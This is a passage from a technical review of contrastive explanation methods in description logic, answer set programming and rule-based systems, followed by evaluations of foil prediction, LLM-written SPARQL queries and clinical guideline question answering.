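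Avoiding a conflict may require inventing individuals. In one example, *a* belongs to the class because two steps along a relation *r* lead from it to an A. The individual *b* cannot be an A or have a direct *r*-link to one without causing a conflict, so a conflict-free explanation has to insert a new individual between *b* and an existing A. In the worst case, the number of invented individuals grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even in EL⊥, which makes the explanation impractical to read.

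The smallest difference by inclusion is the easy case, and the method for finding it runs as follows:

1. Create a variable for every pair of individuals, with one for Alice's side and one for Bob's. The interview ABox has six individuals, so there are 36 pairs.
2. Put every statement that is true of both members of the pairs into the common pattern, and every statement true only on Alice's side into the difference.
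3. Remove statements until Bob's side no longer contradicts the TBox, while keeping enough to put him in the class.
4. Drop whatever the conclusion does not need, from the difference first, then from the common pattern, then from the conflict set.

Each removal takes a call to a reasoner, and the number of calls grows only polynomially. Shrinking the difference first, while the common pattern is still as large as possible, lets shared statements account for most of the explanation.

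### Contrasting classes as well as individuals

Mahmood and colleagues cover more questions. They consider three foils for the fact that *x* belongs to C. The first, that *x* does not belong to C, gives the plain question of why *x* belongs to C, which an ordinary justification answers. The second, that *y* belongs to C, contrasts two individuals. The third, that *x* belongs to D, contrasts two classes and corresponds to a property contrast.

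In their hiring example, qualified AI experts get the job. Anyone who publishes or works in an AI topic is an AI expert, and anyone who publishes in a theory topic is a theorist. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning, an AI topic, and Bob in mathematics, a theory topic. One can ask why Alice got the job and Bob did not, or why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert.

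They require three properties of an answer:

1. It cites the difference between the reasons for the fact and the reasons for the foil. This is Lipton's difference condition.
2. It separates what is already true about the foil from what is missing.
3. It leaves out statements that are alike on both sides, even if they are not identical. "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" should cancel out.

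The last two are there because a literal translation of Lipton fails. He asks for a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the contrasting case. In description logic, this suggests comparing the justification for Alice's job with the abductive hypothesis for Bob's, and keeping whatever appears in only one of them. But the two never overlap, because a justification contains only axioms from the knowledge base and a hypothesis contains only axioms missing from it, so the comparison returns both in full.

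The literal translation can leave out facts the reader needs. Suppose Bob would have got the job if mathematics were an AI topic. Apart from the axioms, the translation then lists that Alice is qualified, that she publishes in machine learning, that machine learning is an AI topic, and that mathematics would be one. Nothing in this list is about Bob, so the reader also needs to be told that he publishes in mathematics, which is not part of the hypothesis because it is already true.

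Mahmood and colleagues therefore compare Alice's justification with the statements that would make up a justification for Bob, including the missing ones. The explanation has four parts: what matters only for the fact, what is true and matters only for the foil, what the foil is missing, and any conflicts, as in the interview example. Two statements about individuals cancel if replacing Alice with Bob turns one into the other. For classes, two axioms cancel if swapping the class names does the same. (The printed definition keeps a statement if it *or* its renamed version is absent from the other side. That would keep "Alice is qualified", so the worked example needs "and" instead of "or".)

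In the job example, one answer is that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob does not. Another is that Alice is an expert because she publishes in machine learning, and Bob would be one if he worked in the field.

### Likeness instead of length

The second answer mixes publishing with working, which is the fault both groups set out to remove. To penalise such mixing, Mahmood and colleagues define the divergence of an explanation as the number of statements and axioms on either side that have no counterpart on the other. The publishing answer has a divergence of 0 and the mixed answer has 4, so they prefer the publishing answer.

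An explanation with low divergence can be long. In one of their examples, an explanation with four members has a divergence of 4. Another lists *n* properties that *x* has and *y* lacks. This takes 2*n* statements, but each has a counterpart, so the divergence is 0. With 50 properties, the explanation preferred for its lower divergence would contain 100 statements.

For two individuals, a divergence of 0 is easy to reach:

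1. Find any justification for the fact.
2. Replace Alice with Bob throughout its statements.
3. Split the result into what the knowledge base contains and what is missing.
4. If the missing statements cause a contradiction, work out which existing ones to remove.

This takes polynomial time in EL and EL⊥. In ALC, it takes a polynomial number of calls to a reasoner, though each call may be slow.

The method is fast because it can start from any justification, but some justifications give worse answers than others. In the interview example, suppose that Bob also has NSF funding. If the program starts from the justification that mentions Alice's group, it will report that Bob has not published at AIJ and does not lead a group. But Bob is already qualified through his funding and needs only the publication. The justification through funding gives this better answer, but both have a divergence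 of 0, so the measure does not distinguish them. Koopmann and colleagues would reject the first, because its difference contains all of the second's and more.

Contrasting two classes is harder, because the axioms that lead to one class usually have no counterpart for the other, so renaming no longer works. Deciding whether an explanation exists with at most a given size, or at most a given divergence, is NP-complete in EL and EXPTIME-complete in ALC. The proof for EL uses the known difficulty of finding a justification of limited size. These results are not directly comparable with those for individuals, since the fast method for individuals guarantees low divergence, not the fewest statements. In the framework of Koopmann and colleagues, finding the fewest missing statements is hard for individuals as well.

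In the theorist question, an informative answer can score no better than an empty one. One candidate is that Bob publishes in mathematics, which is a theory topic and would have to be an AI topic for him to be an AI expert. Bob's publishing cancels out, leaving the two claims about mathematics and the two axioms that use them, so the size and the divergence are both 4. A candidate in which Bob publishes in machine learning instead has a divergence of 6. But the empty answer, that Bob would be an AI expert if he were an AI expert, also scores 4 on both measures, because it contrasts one missing statement with the three members of the justification. Mahmood and colleagues call such hypotheses trivial and leave them out of their examples.

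Contrast can also greatly simplify an explanation. In one example, each step in a chain of *n* classes has two alternative routes, so the fact that *x* belongs to the last class has 2ⁿ justifications, more than a million for 20 steps. If the foil is that *y* belongs to the last class, the axioms cancel whichever route is used, and a single smallest explanation remains: *x* belongs to the first class and *y* does not.

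### What the prototypes produced

Both groups tested Java prototypes on knowledge bases of at most 10,000 axioms from a 2015 competition for OWL reasoners. Their experiments, which involved no readers, measured whether a program can produce the explanations, how long that takes and how large the explanations are.

Koopmann and colleagues looked for differences that were smallest by inclusion, using syntactic explanations. They first removed statements that the rest of the knowledge base already implied, because some files contained every inference, which left nothing to explain. This gave 46 knowledge bases in EL⊥ and 100 in ALCI, which is ALC with inverse relations. They could not generate suitable questions for 21 of the EL⊥ knowledge bases and 17 of the ALCI ones. For another 10 and 13, every explanation had a single difference and nothing in common. After these and a few other exclusions,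 14 EL⊥ and 67 ALCI knowledge bases remained.

For each, they ran five rounds of ten questions. They built a class description of up to five elements by a random walk through the ABox from a randomly chosen individual. The foil was a random individual outside the class that had something in common with the fact. Within a ten-minute limit, the program answered about 35 of the 50 questions on average in both groups.

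Mahmood and colleagues tested only contrasts between individuals, using the renaming method. They started with about 100 candidate knowledge bases and kept 41. Their program picked named classes with at least one member and one non-member, gave priority to facts that the reasoner had to infer, and chose foils related to the fact. It ran five times on each knowledge base.

| Average (range) | Koopmann and colleagues, EL⊥ | Koopmann and colleagues, ALCI | Mahmood and colleagues |
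|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge bases | 14 | 67 | 41 |
| Statements missing for the foil | 1.42 (1–6) | 1.29 (1–5) | 1.00 (0–2) |
| Statements that also hold for the foil | 0.45 (0–4) | 0.34 (0–7) | 0.35 (0–2) |
| Conflicts | None | 0.36 statements (0–9) | In 4% of runs |
| Time in seconds | 2.84 (0.08–386.9) | 8.81 (0.06–493.6) | 0.39 (0.02–3.85) |

The renaming method needs only one justification, while the other prototype collects the statements from all justifications and builds a large structure of pairs before it starts cutting that structure down. Koopmann and colleagues were surprised at how long that took, and see room for more specialised methods. Conflicts were rare, which they take as a sign that conflict-free explanations could be feasible in practice, despite the worst case.

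The minimum reported in the last column should be 1, because a foil with no missing statements would follow from the knowledge base and so would not be a foil.

The explanations are very short, which reflects the test data more than the methods. The common part averaged 0.45 statements, so at least 55% of the explanations had no common part. In the other experiment, the fact's justification averaged 1.35 statements about individuals, so in at least 65% of cases it was a single statement. On average, 13.5% of the statements were common to fact and foil. A typical explanation therefore states only that *a* has some property that *b* lacks.

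Koopmann and colleagues attribute this to simple ABoxes. When an individual has only one link to another, a class description of five elements has very little to refer to. The fault in the interview example, with leadership on one side and funding on the other, can occur only when there are at least two routes to the same class. When there is only one, an ordinary justification and an ordinary hypothesis already match. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how often the new definitions improve on the old tools. Programs also picked the questions by looking for foils that had something in common with the fact, and a person might have chosen quite different comparisons.

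The renaming method may lower the common share further. It changes Alice to Bob but keeps every other individual the same, so two people count as alike only if they have published in the same journal or work for the same group.

### Rules, birds and donkeys

Before these papers, Kean (1998) had already combined contrastive explanation with abduction in *A characterization of contrastive explanations computation*. As Mahmood and colleagues describe Kean's approach, it explains a contrast by giving the difference between the minimal models of the fact and those of the foil. These are the states of affairs in which each would be true, with nothing unnecessary added. Mahmood and colleagues also take from Kean the rule that a foil should be of the same type as the fact.

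Answer set programming, a style of logic programming for search and planning problems, has its own version. A program consists of rules, and its answer sets are the solutions that the rules support. Unlike OWL, it makes the closed-world assumption, so whatever the rules cannot derive is false. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, illustrate contrast with a program about the donkey from the Bremen Town Musicians:

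- An old donkey gets sold unless it is a musician.
- A donkey is a musician unless it gets sold.
- A donkey over 10 is old.
- No musician is over 21.

The only donkey is 25, and in the only answer set it is sold. To explain why it is sold rather than a musician, the method looks for the program closest to the original that has an answer set with the foil (the donkey is a musician) and without the fact (it is sold). It then compares the rules behind each outcome. Here the closest change is to delete the last rule, which sets the age limit. The explanation is that the donkey is sold because it is old and not a musician, but without the age limit it could have been a musician.

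The obstacle in this answer is a rule. Under the description logic definitions, a policy could never be the obstacle, because the axioms stay fixed and a conflict set contains only statements about individuals. But the policy may be the useful part of the explanation for someone who wants to challenge a decision.

Eiter and colleagues survey fifteen groups of methods, and only this one addresses "why this but not that" directly, although several others can handle the question after a translation. *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs* describes a tool for this approach that performs well on small and medium-sized problems.

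*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines contrast for propositional logic, where statements have no inner structure. Given two cases, one with property φ and one with property ψ, the output is a triple (θ, θ′, χ) with the smallest possible total length, such that θ together with χ explains the first case and θ′ together with χ explains the second. The length of a shared condition counts once if it is in χ and twice if it is in both θ and θ′, so minimising the total length favours putting shared conditions in χ. When someone asks why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in χ, if it appears at all.

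Their bird example has only one actual case. A classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body and webbed feet or a grey wing. The bird in question has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, is large, and has no grey wing. Two versions of the definition give different answers to "why a pelican and not a seagull?":

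| What the definition keeps short | What would have made it a seagull |
|---|---|
| The reasons for each label | No pouch, small, with a grey wing |
| The change to this bird | No pouch and small |

The first answer includes a grey wing because "grey wing" is a shorter condition than "white body and webbed feet", even though the bird already has both of the latter. The renaming method makes the same mistake with Bob's funding. A short reason for the foil is not necessarily close to the actual case. When the foil is "not φ", the second version gives a smallest set of features whose change alters the label, which links it to the narrower sense of "contrastive" in machine learning.

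The main problems here are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder than NP. Geibinger and colleagues solve them by translating them into answer set programs.

### The soups, and what a query cannot do

To apply the definition of Koopmann and colleagues to the soups, we need a class that contains only one of them. Suppose we have an axiom that a dish is seasonal if it has an ingredient available in a current season, and the graph lists autumn as current. We can then ask why the squash soup is seasonal and the broccoli soup is not.

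| | Squash soup | Broccoli soup |
|---|---|---|
| Com: the dish has ingredient y | y is squash: true | y is broccoli: true |
| Com: z is a current season | z is autumn: true | z is autumn: true |
| Diff: y is available in z | True | Missing |

Both halves now concern the season. If someone adds that broccoli is available in autumn, the broccoli soup becomes seasonal too and the question no longer arises, whereas the printed food query still returned autumn as a reason. But the definition also accepts squash as the broccoli soup's half of the contrast, which gives the true but unhelpful answer that the broccoli soup has no recorded squash.

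Accounting for the allergy requires a different class. Suppose only broccoli-free dishes are safe for UserA, nothing is both broccoli-free and made with broccoli, and someone has recorded the squash soup as broccoli-free. The difference is that the broccoli soup has no such record. Adding one would contradict the triple that lists broccoli as an ingredient of the soup, and this triple can form the conflict set. The reason against the broccoli soup, which had to go in the class Foil in the food ontology, therefore appears here as a conflict. Programs that favour explanations without conflicts would omit such reasons whenever a dish can belong to the class for another reason.

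A SPARQL endpoint, a service that answers queries over a stored graph, could find the matches for such a pattern once somebody has written it, but it does not find the pattern itself. Finding the pattern requires a reasoner that can test many hypothetical versions of the knowledge base, with some statements added and others removed, and keep cutting until nothing superfluous is left. An endpoint answers only from the graph as it stands, even if its answers include inferred triples. Both prototypes therefore call OWL reasoners from a separate program.

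They also need axioms that determine what belongs to the class. For the interviews, these are the hiring rules. Health Coach recommends dishes with a learned model, so "seasonal" and "safe" are classes we supplied, and the result explains why the squash soup belongs to them, not why the model recommended it.

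## From the user's words to a fact, a foil and a query

The food queries start from a question that a person has already written into the graph. A real user types something like "Why this soup?" without specifying a type of explanation or a second dish. To answer this, a system has to choose a type of explanation, identify the fact, work out the foil and write a query. An early mistake can easily go unnoticed because the later steps will still run.

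### Choosing a type

Researchers have mostly approached the first task by collecting the questions people ask. In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what users of context-aware applications wanted to know, and sorted the questions into kinds such as "What?", "Why?", "Why not?", "What if?" and "How to?". Miller notes that "Why not?" questions were common. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller published the XAI Question Bank in 2020, drawing on interviews with 20 design practitioners. It has similar categories and adds questions about a system's data and performance, and about what would change a result or leave it the same.

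The Explanation Ontology instead starts from types of explanation and gives a typical question for each. Some of these questions are close to what people say, such as "Why this not that?", but few users would ask for a contextual explanation by requesting "broader information" about the situation, which is the ontology's phrase.

Such lists help designers plan, but a short question can fit several types. Suppose a doctor asks "Why this drug?" after a system recommends Drug B for a patient with high blood sugar. Any of these invented answers could be a good one:

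| Type | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | Drug A would not lower the patient's blood sugar enough |
| Contextual | The patient travels a lot, and Drug B needs no refrigeration |
| Scientific | Drug B worked in a large trial |
| Case-based | Similar patients did well on Drug B |
| Trace-based | The patient's record matched a rule that selects Drug B |

The choice of answer depends on who is asking and what they are doing, so classifying the question as "Why?" does not settle it. A doctor weighing two drugs probably wants the first answer, and an engineer debugging the system wants the last.

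### Identifying the fact

The fact is often the easiest part to find. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) uses the example of a smart office, where rules control the lights and other devices. A user who wants an explanation scans a tag on a device or fills in a form, and the system takes the most recent event involving that device as the fact. A food recommender could identify the fact with a "Why?" button beside each dish.

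The fact is harder to extract from free text. A user may ask MetaExplainer why a woman of 60 with a certain body mass index (BMI) is more likely to have diabetes. The system then has to extract her age, sex and BMI, and the claim that her risk is high. It should also check that claim, since on van Fraassen's account a why-question does not arise if its topic is false.

### What people take the foil to be

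As with Adam's apple, an answer that fits one foil may not fit another, so the listener has to work out which one the asker means, using clues such as the question's wording and the background. In 1989, the psychologist Ann McGill asked students to explain their choice of major. They tended to talk about themselves when asked "Why did you in particular choose this major?" and about the major when asked "Why did you choose this major in particular?" Hilton and Slugoski argued in 1986 that people pick as causes the conditions that are abnormal given what they take for granted. In later experiments, cited in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), Chin-Parker and Bradner found that changing the background information changes the style of explanation people give.

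The comparison can change which thing people call the cause. *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* reports experiments where two things interact and neither is more obviously the cause. How strongly participants rated the gas as the prime cause depended on the contrast situation in concrete scenarios about carbon dioxide (F(2,116) = 4.51, p = 0.013) and in abstract ones (F(2,116) = 13.91, p < 0.001), where the effect was stronger.

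Besch and Gerstenberg tested directly how people infer an unstated foil. They wrote five scenarios with three variations each, and gave all 15 to each of 200 people. In one, Sally opens a window. The participants formed four groups, each with a different task:

- One group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the asker had meant from three options, each with a different foil.
- A second group, who did not know what Sally had done, chose what could happen next.
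- A third chose the alternative closest to what had happened.
- A fourth chose what could have happened instead.

The fourth group's choices best predicted the first group's, accounting for 67% of the variation in the choice of foil, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for people's expectations before the event. In one variation, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the event, Frank seems likely to act. But once we know that Sally opened the window, the natural foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning.

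The three predictors were strongly related. People's judgments of what could happen next and what could have happened instead had a correlation of 0.86, so the study cannot separate them cleanly. Participants also chose from a fixed list and read the questions without hearing which word the speaker stressed.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models, 50 times each. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 cases, GPT-5.2's in 10, and two smaller models' in 6 and 5. Random guessing would match in 5 on average. More recent models may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that, for now, chatbot users may need to state the foil themselves.

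### Strategies for a program

The simplest strategy is to negate the fact. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) does this for a vehicle that drove down road A. It supposes that the vehicle did not, finds that the journey would have taken longer, and concludes that the vehicle chose road A to save time. The example works because it narrows "not road A", which also includes staying parked, to "a different route". Miller reports that Lipton thought answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to listing all the causes of P.

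A program could instead ask the user for the foil, which is the most reliable way to get it. Miller points out that someone who names a foil also reveals which part of the system they do not understand, but he warns that getting people to supply one may be difficult or even infeasible.

Another approach is to use the system's second choice as the foil. This takes little work if the system ranks its options, but the user may not have expected that option. If Health Coach ranked pumpkin soup just below squash soup, comparing the two would mean little to a user who had never considered pumpkin soup.

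Finally, a program can predict what the user expected. Miller suggests looking for what would have been normal, perhaps with help from the user's eye gaze or gestures. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares predicted foils with random foils and foils that users enter.

### Predicting the foil in a smart office

Herbold and colleagues built a predictor of this last kind. The foil is always an action that the user expected from one of the office's rules, and the method first distinguishes three situations:

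1. If the system did something else, the program scores the other rules on all four factors below.
2. If the system did nothing, it uses only the last three factors, because there is no rule to compare with.
3. If an error occurred, it takes the last rule that fired before the error and needs no scores.

The factors are:

- **Similar conditions.** The program divides the number of conditions two rules share by the number of different conditions they have between them. For example, one rule turns on a fan if the room is above 25°C and someone is in it. Another turns on the air conditioning under the same two conditions if it is also summer. Their similarity is 2/3.
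- **Ownership.** The score is 1 if the person asking created the rule, and 0 otherwise.
- **Frequency.** This is how often the rule has fired in a certain period.
- **Earlier explanations.** This is how often the system has explained the rule.

Herbold and colleagues combine these scores with TOPSIS, a standard method for ranking options on several criteria. It rescales each column, then builds an imaginary best rule from the highest value in each column and an imaginary worst rule from the lowest. A rule's final score is its distance from the worst, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the best.

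In the first test, a few people have stayed in the meeting room after a meeting, so the light outside is still orange. Alice thinks the room is empty and asks why. Three rules could have given a different light:

| Rule | Similar conditions | Alice's rule? | Times fired | Times explained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room empty: green | 0.333 | 1 | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
| Evening: off | 0 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |
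| Rain at lunchtime: blue | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |

The green rule is 0.368 from the worst and 0.075 from the best, and 0.368/(0.368 + 0.075) is 0.83. The program therefore explains why the light is orange instead of green, as Alice wanted to know, and cites the sensor that detects people in the room.

The second test is less convincing. Bob wrote the rain rule, and on a rainy day he asks why the light is orange. The program correctly picks blue as the foil, but none of the four factors depends on whether it is raining. If the numbers in the table stayed the same and only the ownership column changed to suit Bob, the green rule would score 0.55 and the rain rule 0.50, so the program would choose the wrong foil. It would choose the right one if, for example, the system had explained only the rain rule to him. The outcome depends more on records of past use than on the present situation.

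The answer Bob gets is also incomplete. It tells him the light is orange instead of blue because the room is occupied. But it is raining, so the conditions for blue hold too, and Bob still doesn't know why Alice's rule took priority over his. The template for this situation cites only the conditions of the rule that fired, which works for Alice because the orange and green rules depend on the same thing.

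In the other tests, the program's explanation for a light that stayed off is an installation error. Its explanation to Alice for a light that did not turn green is motion in the room or an open door. The actual cause was the open door, but the program lists both because it negates the rule's conditions without identifying which one failed.

Herbold and colleagues present the four tests to show that their approach is feasible. They wrote the scenarios themselves, made up the frequencies and explanation counts in the table, and gave all factors equal weight for simplicity. The tests do not measure how often the program would guess a real user's foil. The experiment with Sally suggests one weakness, since people infer the foil partly from what happened, and only one of the four factors, the similarity of conditions, takes the event into account.

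### MetaExplainer, stage by stage

MetaExplainer covers more of the steps from question to answer. *MetaExplainer* and Chari's thesis test it on 768 diabetes records, with a model that predicts who has the disease.

| Stage | What happens | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | A fine-tuned language model, Llama 3, turns the question into a type of explanation and a logical form | Correct type for 27 of 53 questions; F1 score of 59% for the logical form |
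| Delegate | A program looks up a suitable explanation method and runs it | Faithfulness of 0.71 for feature importances; fidelity of 0.31 for rules |
| Synthesis | A language model writes the answer from the method's output | Answer relevance 66%; use of context 67%; faithfulness 25% |

To train the first stage, the developers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the ontology's typical questions and had it generate 279 more, each with a type and a logical form. People then checked the results. The fine-tuned model recognised 11 of the 12 rationale questions in the test set and all three counterfactual ones. It recognised one of the 14 case-based questions and none of the five contrastive ones, although phrases such as "rather than" should make contrastive questions easy to spot.

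Five questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the labels may be part of the problem. Chari's example of a contrastive question, "Why is the patient's A1C important for their Diabetes?", mentions no alternative. (A1C is a measure of blood sugar.) In a separate check of all 279 questions, the next stage could not use 21% of the model's outputs.

The second stage uses the same SPARQL query for every question. The query looks up the explanation type in the Explanation Ontology and returns the methods that can produce it. For contrastive explanations, the method is SHAP, which calculates how much each feature moved a prediction away from the model's average output. The foil is therefore always the average prediction, even if the user had a different one in mind.

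The last stage retrieves the type's definition from the ontology and includes it in the prompt. The 25% faithfulness score is the most worrying result, because it estimates the share of an answer's claims that the supplied data support. *MetaExplainer* reports 70% faithfulness in its abstract, but that figure is for SHAP's feature importances, not the text users read.

### Language models that write the query

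A system could have a language model write a query for each question instead of using fixed queries. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, tried this with a new ontology for an archive of brain scans. They put the whole ontology, about 18,000 tokens, into the prompt and tested eight versions of the open-weight Qwen models on 21 questions. The best model, with 27 billion parameters, answered all 21 correctly, while an 8-billion-parameter model answered 24% correctly.

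To find out what the models relied on, Fitch and Kurtz removed information from the ontology. These are the best results for each version:

| What the model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full ontology | 100% |
| No comments or labels | 81% |
| Short lists that keep the readable names | 62–71% |
| Generic names in place of readable ones | 5–19% |

The models evidently inferred what a relation meant largely from its name, such as `hasHandedness`. They would probably not get a perfect score on new questions, because Fitch and Kurtz refined the ontology, the prompt and the test questions together, and rewrote whatever confused the model. The test questions call for lists, filters and counts, and none is a why-question. A model that can find every subject over 42 may still include facts that both options share, which a contrastive answer must leave out.

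Earlier results also suggest that SPARQL's syntax is rarely the main difficulty for capable models. *InteracSPARQL* (2025) found that models failed because they chose the wrong identifiers or misunderstood the question. When given a correct English description of the query, they wrote nearly perfect queries.

The most common error in *SPARQL-LLM* (2025), with 20 cases, was using the right name from the wrong vocabulary, such as one of two relations called "origin" in DBpedia. In another 11 cases, the reference query was wrong. Removing example queries from the prompt hurt performance most. Removing class descriptions hurt performance on a company's own graph but hardly at all on DBpedia, which the model had already partly memorised. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) likewise concludes that models rely on memorised data, so scores on well-known graphs may overstate performance on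 new ones.

*Automating SPARQL Query Translations between DBpedia and Wikidata* (2025) lists other errors, including wrong or missing properties and the use of a class where the query needs an individual. Similar mistakes would be easy to make with the food ontology. A model looking for the rejected dish might reasonably search the class Foil because of its name. The query would be valid, but it would return broccoli, which is a reason against the dish, instead of the broccoli soup. Fitch and Kurtz's results suggest that a clearer class name or a comment would help.

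### A valid query for the wrong question

Suppose Health Coach usually proposes salads, and UserA asks "Why this soup?" to find out why today is different. A program guesses that the foil is the broccoli soup, because UserA likes it. The query returns Autumn and Broccoli, and UserA reads, "Squash soup is in season, and you are allergic to broccoli." Both statements are true, but UserA still doesn't know why Health Coach didn't propose a salad.

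None of the usual checks would catch this mistake, which happened before anyone wrote the query. The query is valid, its result is not empty, and the result would match a reference answer for the question in the graph.

In an example from Chari's thesis, MetaExplainer gives a fluent answer that doesn't address the question. The question is why the model relied on a BMI of 24 for a 40-year-old man rather than a BMI of 18 for a 50-year-old woman, each with a different family-history score. MetaExplainer treated this comparison of two people as a counterfactual question. Its answer reports that no records match and gives an average age of 7.9 years, although everyone in the dataset is a woman aged at least 21. It adds that different ages and BMIs would probably lead to different outcomes, but it never compares the two people.

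A system can make a wrong guess easier to notice by naming the foil in its answer. Herbold and colleagues, for example, write that the light is orange "instead of the expected green light". An answer to UserA could begin "Compared with the broccoli soup", and UserA could reply that the question was about salad. Fitch and Kurtz's interface shows users the generated query and can describe it in plain language, which also lets them spot some misreadings.

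## What tests of these explanations have shown

An answer that names its foil helps a user notice a wrong guess, but only a test can show whether the user then understands more or decides better. Few such tests exist. The ontology developers mostly checked whether their queries returned the expected answers. For contextual explanations, Chari and colleagues also showed a prototype to doctors and recorded their comments. A few other researchers have run experiments comparing people given one kind of explanation with people given another kind or none.

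### Questions the ontology has to answer

Padhiar and colleagues tested the food ontology against its three competency questions, without users. They chose this method because it is the accepted standard for evaluating an ontology, and it reveals gaps. For example, an ontology with no class for seasons could not express the answer that squash is in season.

Passing is weaker evidence, because the same people usually write the question, the data, the query and the expected answer. One of the five questions that Tetherless World lists for the Explanation Ontology asks which example questions people have identified for counterfactual explanations. The query finds the counterfactual explanations in the graph and returns the text of the questions attached to them:

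- "What if the major problem was a fasting plasma glucose?"
- "What other factors about the patient does the system know of?"

The second question would fit a contextual explanation better, because it doesn't ask what would have happened if something had been different. The query still works correctly, so the test cannot show that a question has been placed under the wrong type of explanation.

A small panel from the developers' own lab vetted these five questions, and people from the lab also looked at the questions for the later version. Tiddi counted six competency questions about designing systems and seven about the use cases in that version, and asked in her review for the Semantic Web Journal whether the intended users had evaluated the ontology. Colleagues can judge whether a question is sensible, but they probably share many of the developers' assumptions. In a stronger test, designers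 from elsewhere would plan a system with the ontology and without it.

### Guideline advice for a kidney risk score

Chari and colleagues trained their kidney risk model on insurance claims from 2013 to 2017, from a database of more than 5 million patients. They included only people aged 19 to 64 with type 2 diabetes, and the model predicts risk for the year after diagnosis. For each prediction, SHAP lists the diagnoses that contributed most.

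A doctor who sees high blood pressure on that list may want to know what to do about it. The program uses the patient's record to fill in question templates, producing questions such as "What can be done for essential hypertension?" It then looks for answers among 2,379 sentences that Chari and colleagues extracted from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines. BERT, an early language model, and four variants of it pick out the sentences that seem to answer the question.

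The researchers tried to fix two weaknesses in these models. The models sometimes returned sentences about the wrong subject, so a second program used medical vocabularies to label the diseases and drugs in each sentence. It could then remove sentences that didn't match the question, or favour those about closely related diseases. The models also could not determine whether a patient's blood sugar value fell within the range a guideline mentions, so the researchers added rules for comparing numbers.

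The table gives the best score any model achieved on each measure. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant sentences are near the top of the list.

| Questions | Measure | Language model alone | With medical vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 about diseases | Mean average precision | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 71 about diseases | Share of relevant sentences in the top ten | 0.35 | 0.41 |
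| 6 about drugs | Mean average precision | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 6 about drugs | Share of relevant sentences in the top ten | 0.23 | 0.23 |

On the disease questions, the first sentence in the list was relevant a little less than half the time. Results were better on the drug questions, perhaps because guidelines mention drugs by name, but there were only six of these questions. The reported gains from the vocabularies may be too high, since for each model Chari and colleagues report whichever strategy scored best on these same questions. One author marked the correct sentences by hand, and a clinician on the team checked some of them.

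The rules for numbers were right in about 80% of 18 comparisons. In every error, the program accepted a sentence that did not apply to the patient's value. A doctor could therefore read advice meant for patients with much higher blood sugar.

### What four doctors said

Chari and colleagues put the risk score, the contributing factors and the guideline answers on a dashboard, and showed it to four clinicians in separate sessions. Each reviewed three patients, drawn at random from 20 that a program had chosen to represent the high-risk group. The clinicians imagined they were about to treat these patients for the first time, and thought aloud while a researcher operated the dashboard.

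All four saw value in connecting the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. One reported learning about a link between celiac disease and abdominal pain in people with diabetes. They also wanted to know which risk factors a patient could change, whether any current medication could harm the kidneys, and how the patient's laboratory values had changed over time, none of which the dashboard showed. Another question was how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease, which a diabetes guideline is unlikely to cover.

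Three of the authors sorted the comments into four themes with 12 sub-themes and judged that their data sources could address six of the 12. The sessions took place midway through development, and the team used the comments to improve the dashboard, so the panel's reactions are to an earlier version.

Such comments are evidence of plausibility, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines as whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people. The paper distinguishes this from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. The panel could not measure utility because nobody used the dashboard without the guideline answers or checked whether the clinicians' decisions were better with them.

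### Newer systems on clinical guidelines

Systems built on language models newer than BERT answer questions about guidelines much better. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, divided 300 British guidelines into 10,195 passages and tested their search on 7,901 queries. The right passage came first 81% of the time and was among the first ten 99.1% of the time. A language model then wrote an answer from the passages. Seven experts rated GPT-4.1's answers as 98.7% accurate.

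In *ClinicBot* (2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal describe a chatbot built on the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. It reached 96% accuracy on 30 questions about diabetes. Its interface can also calculate a patient's diabetes risk and suggest what to do. This is close to what Chari and colleagues built, but the 30 questions did not test it.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models 222 questions based on four heart and diabetes guidelines, and told the models to support every claim with an exact quotation. Another language model judged whether each quotation supported the whole claim. In the best systems, the quotations fully supported 72–78% of claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37% of them. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations,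 the figure rose to 85%. Most of the unsupported claims therefore had support in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little of it.

These scores are not directly comparable with BERT's because the questions and measures differ, but they suggest that finding the right guideline passage is no longer the main difficulty. It is harder to show a doctor enough of the source to check the answer quickly. These tests also don't measure whether the answer helps a doctor interpret a risk score.

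### Contrastive explanations and trust

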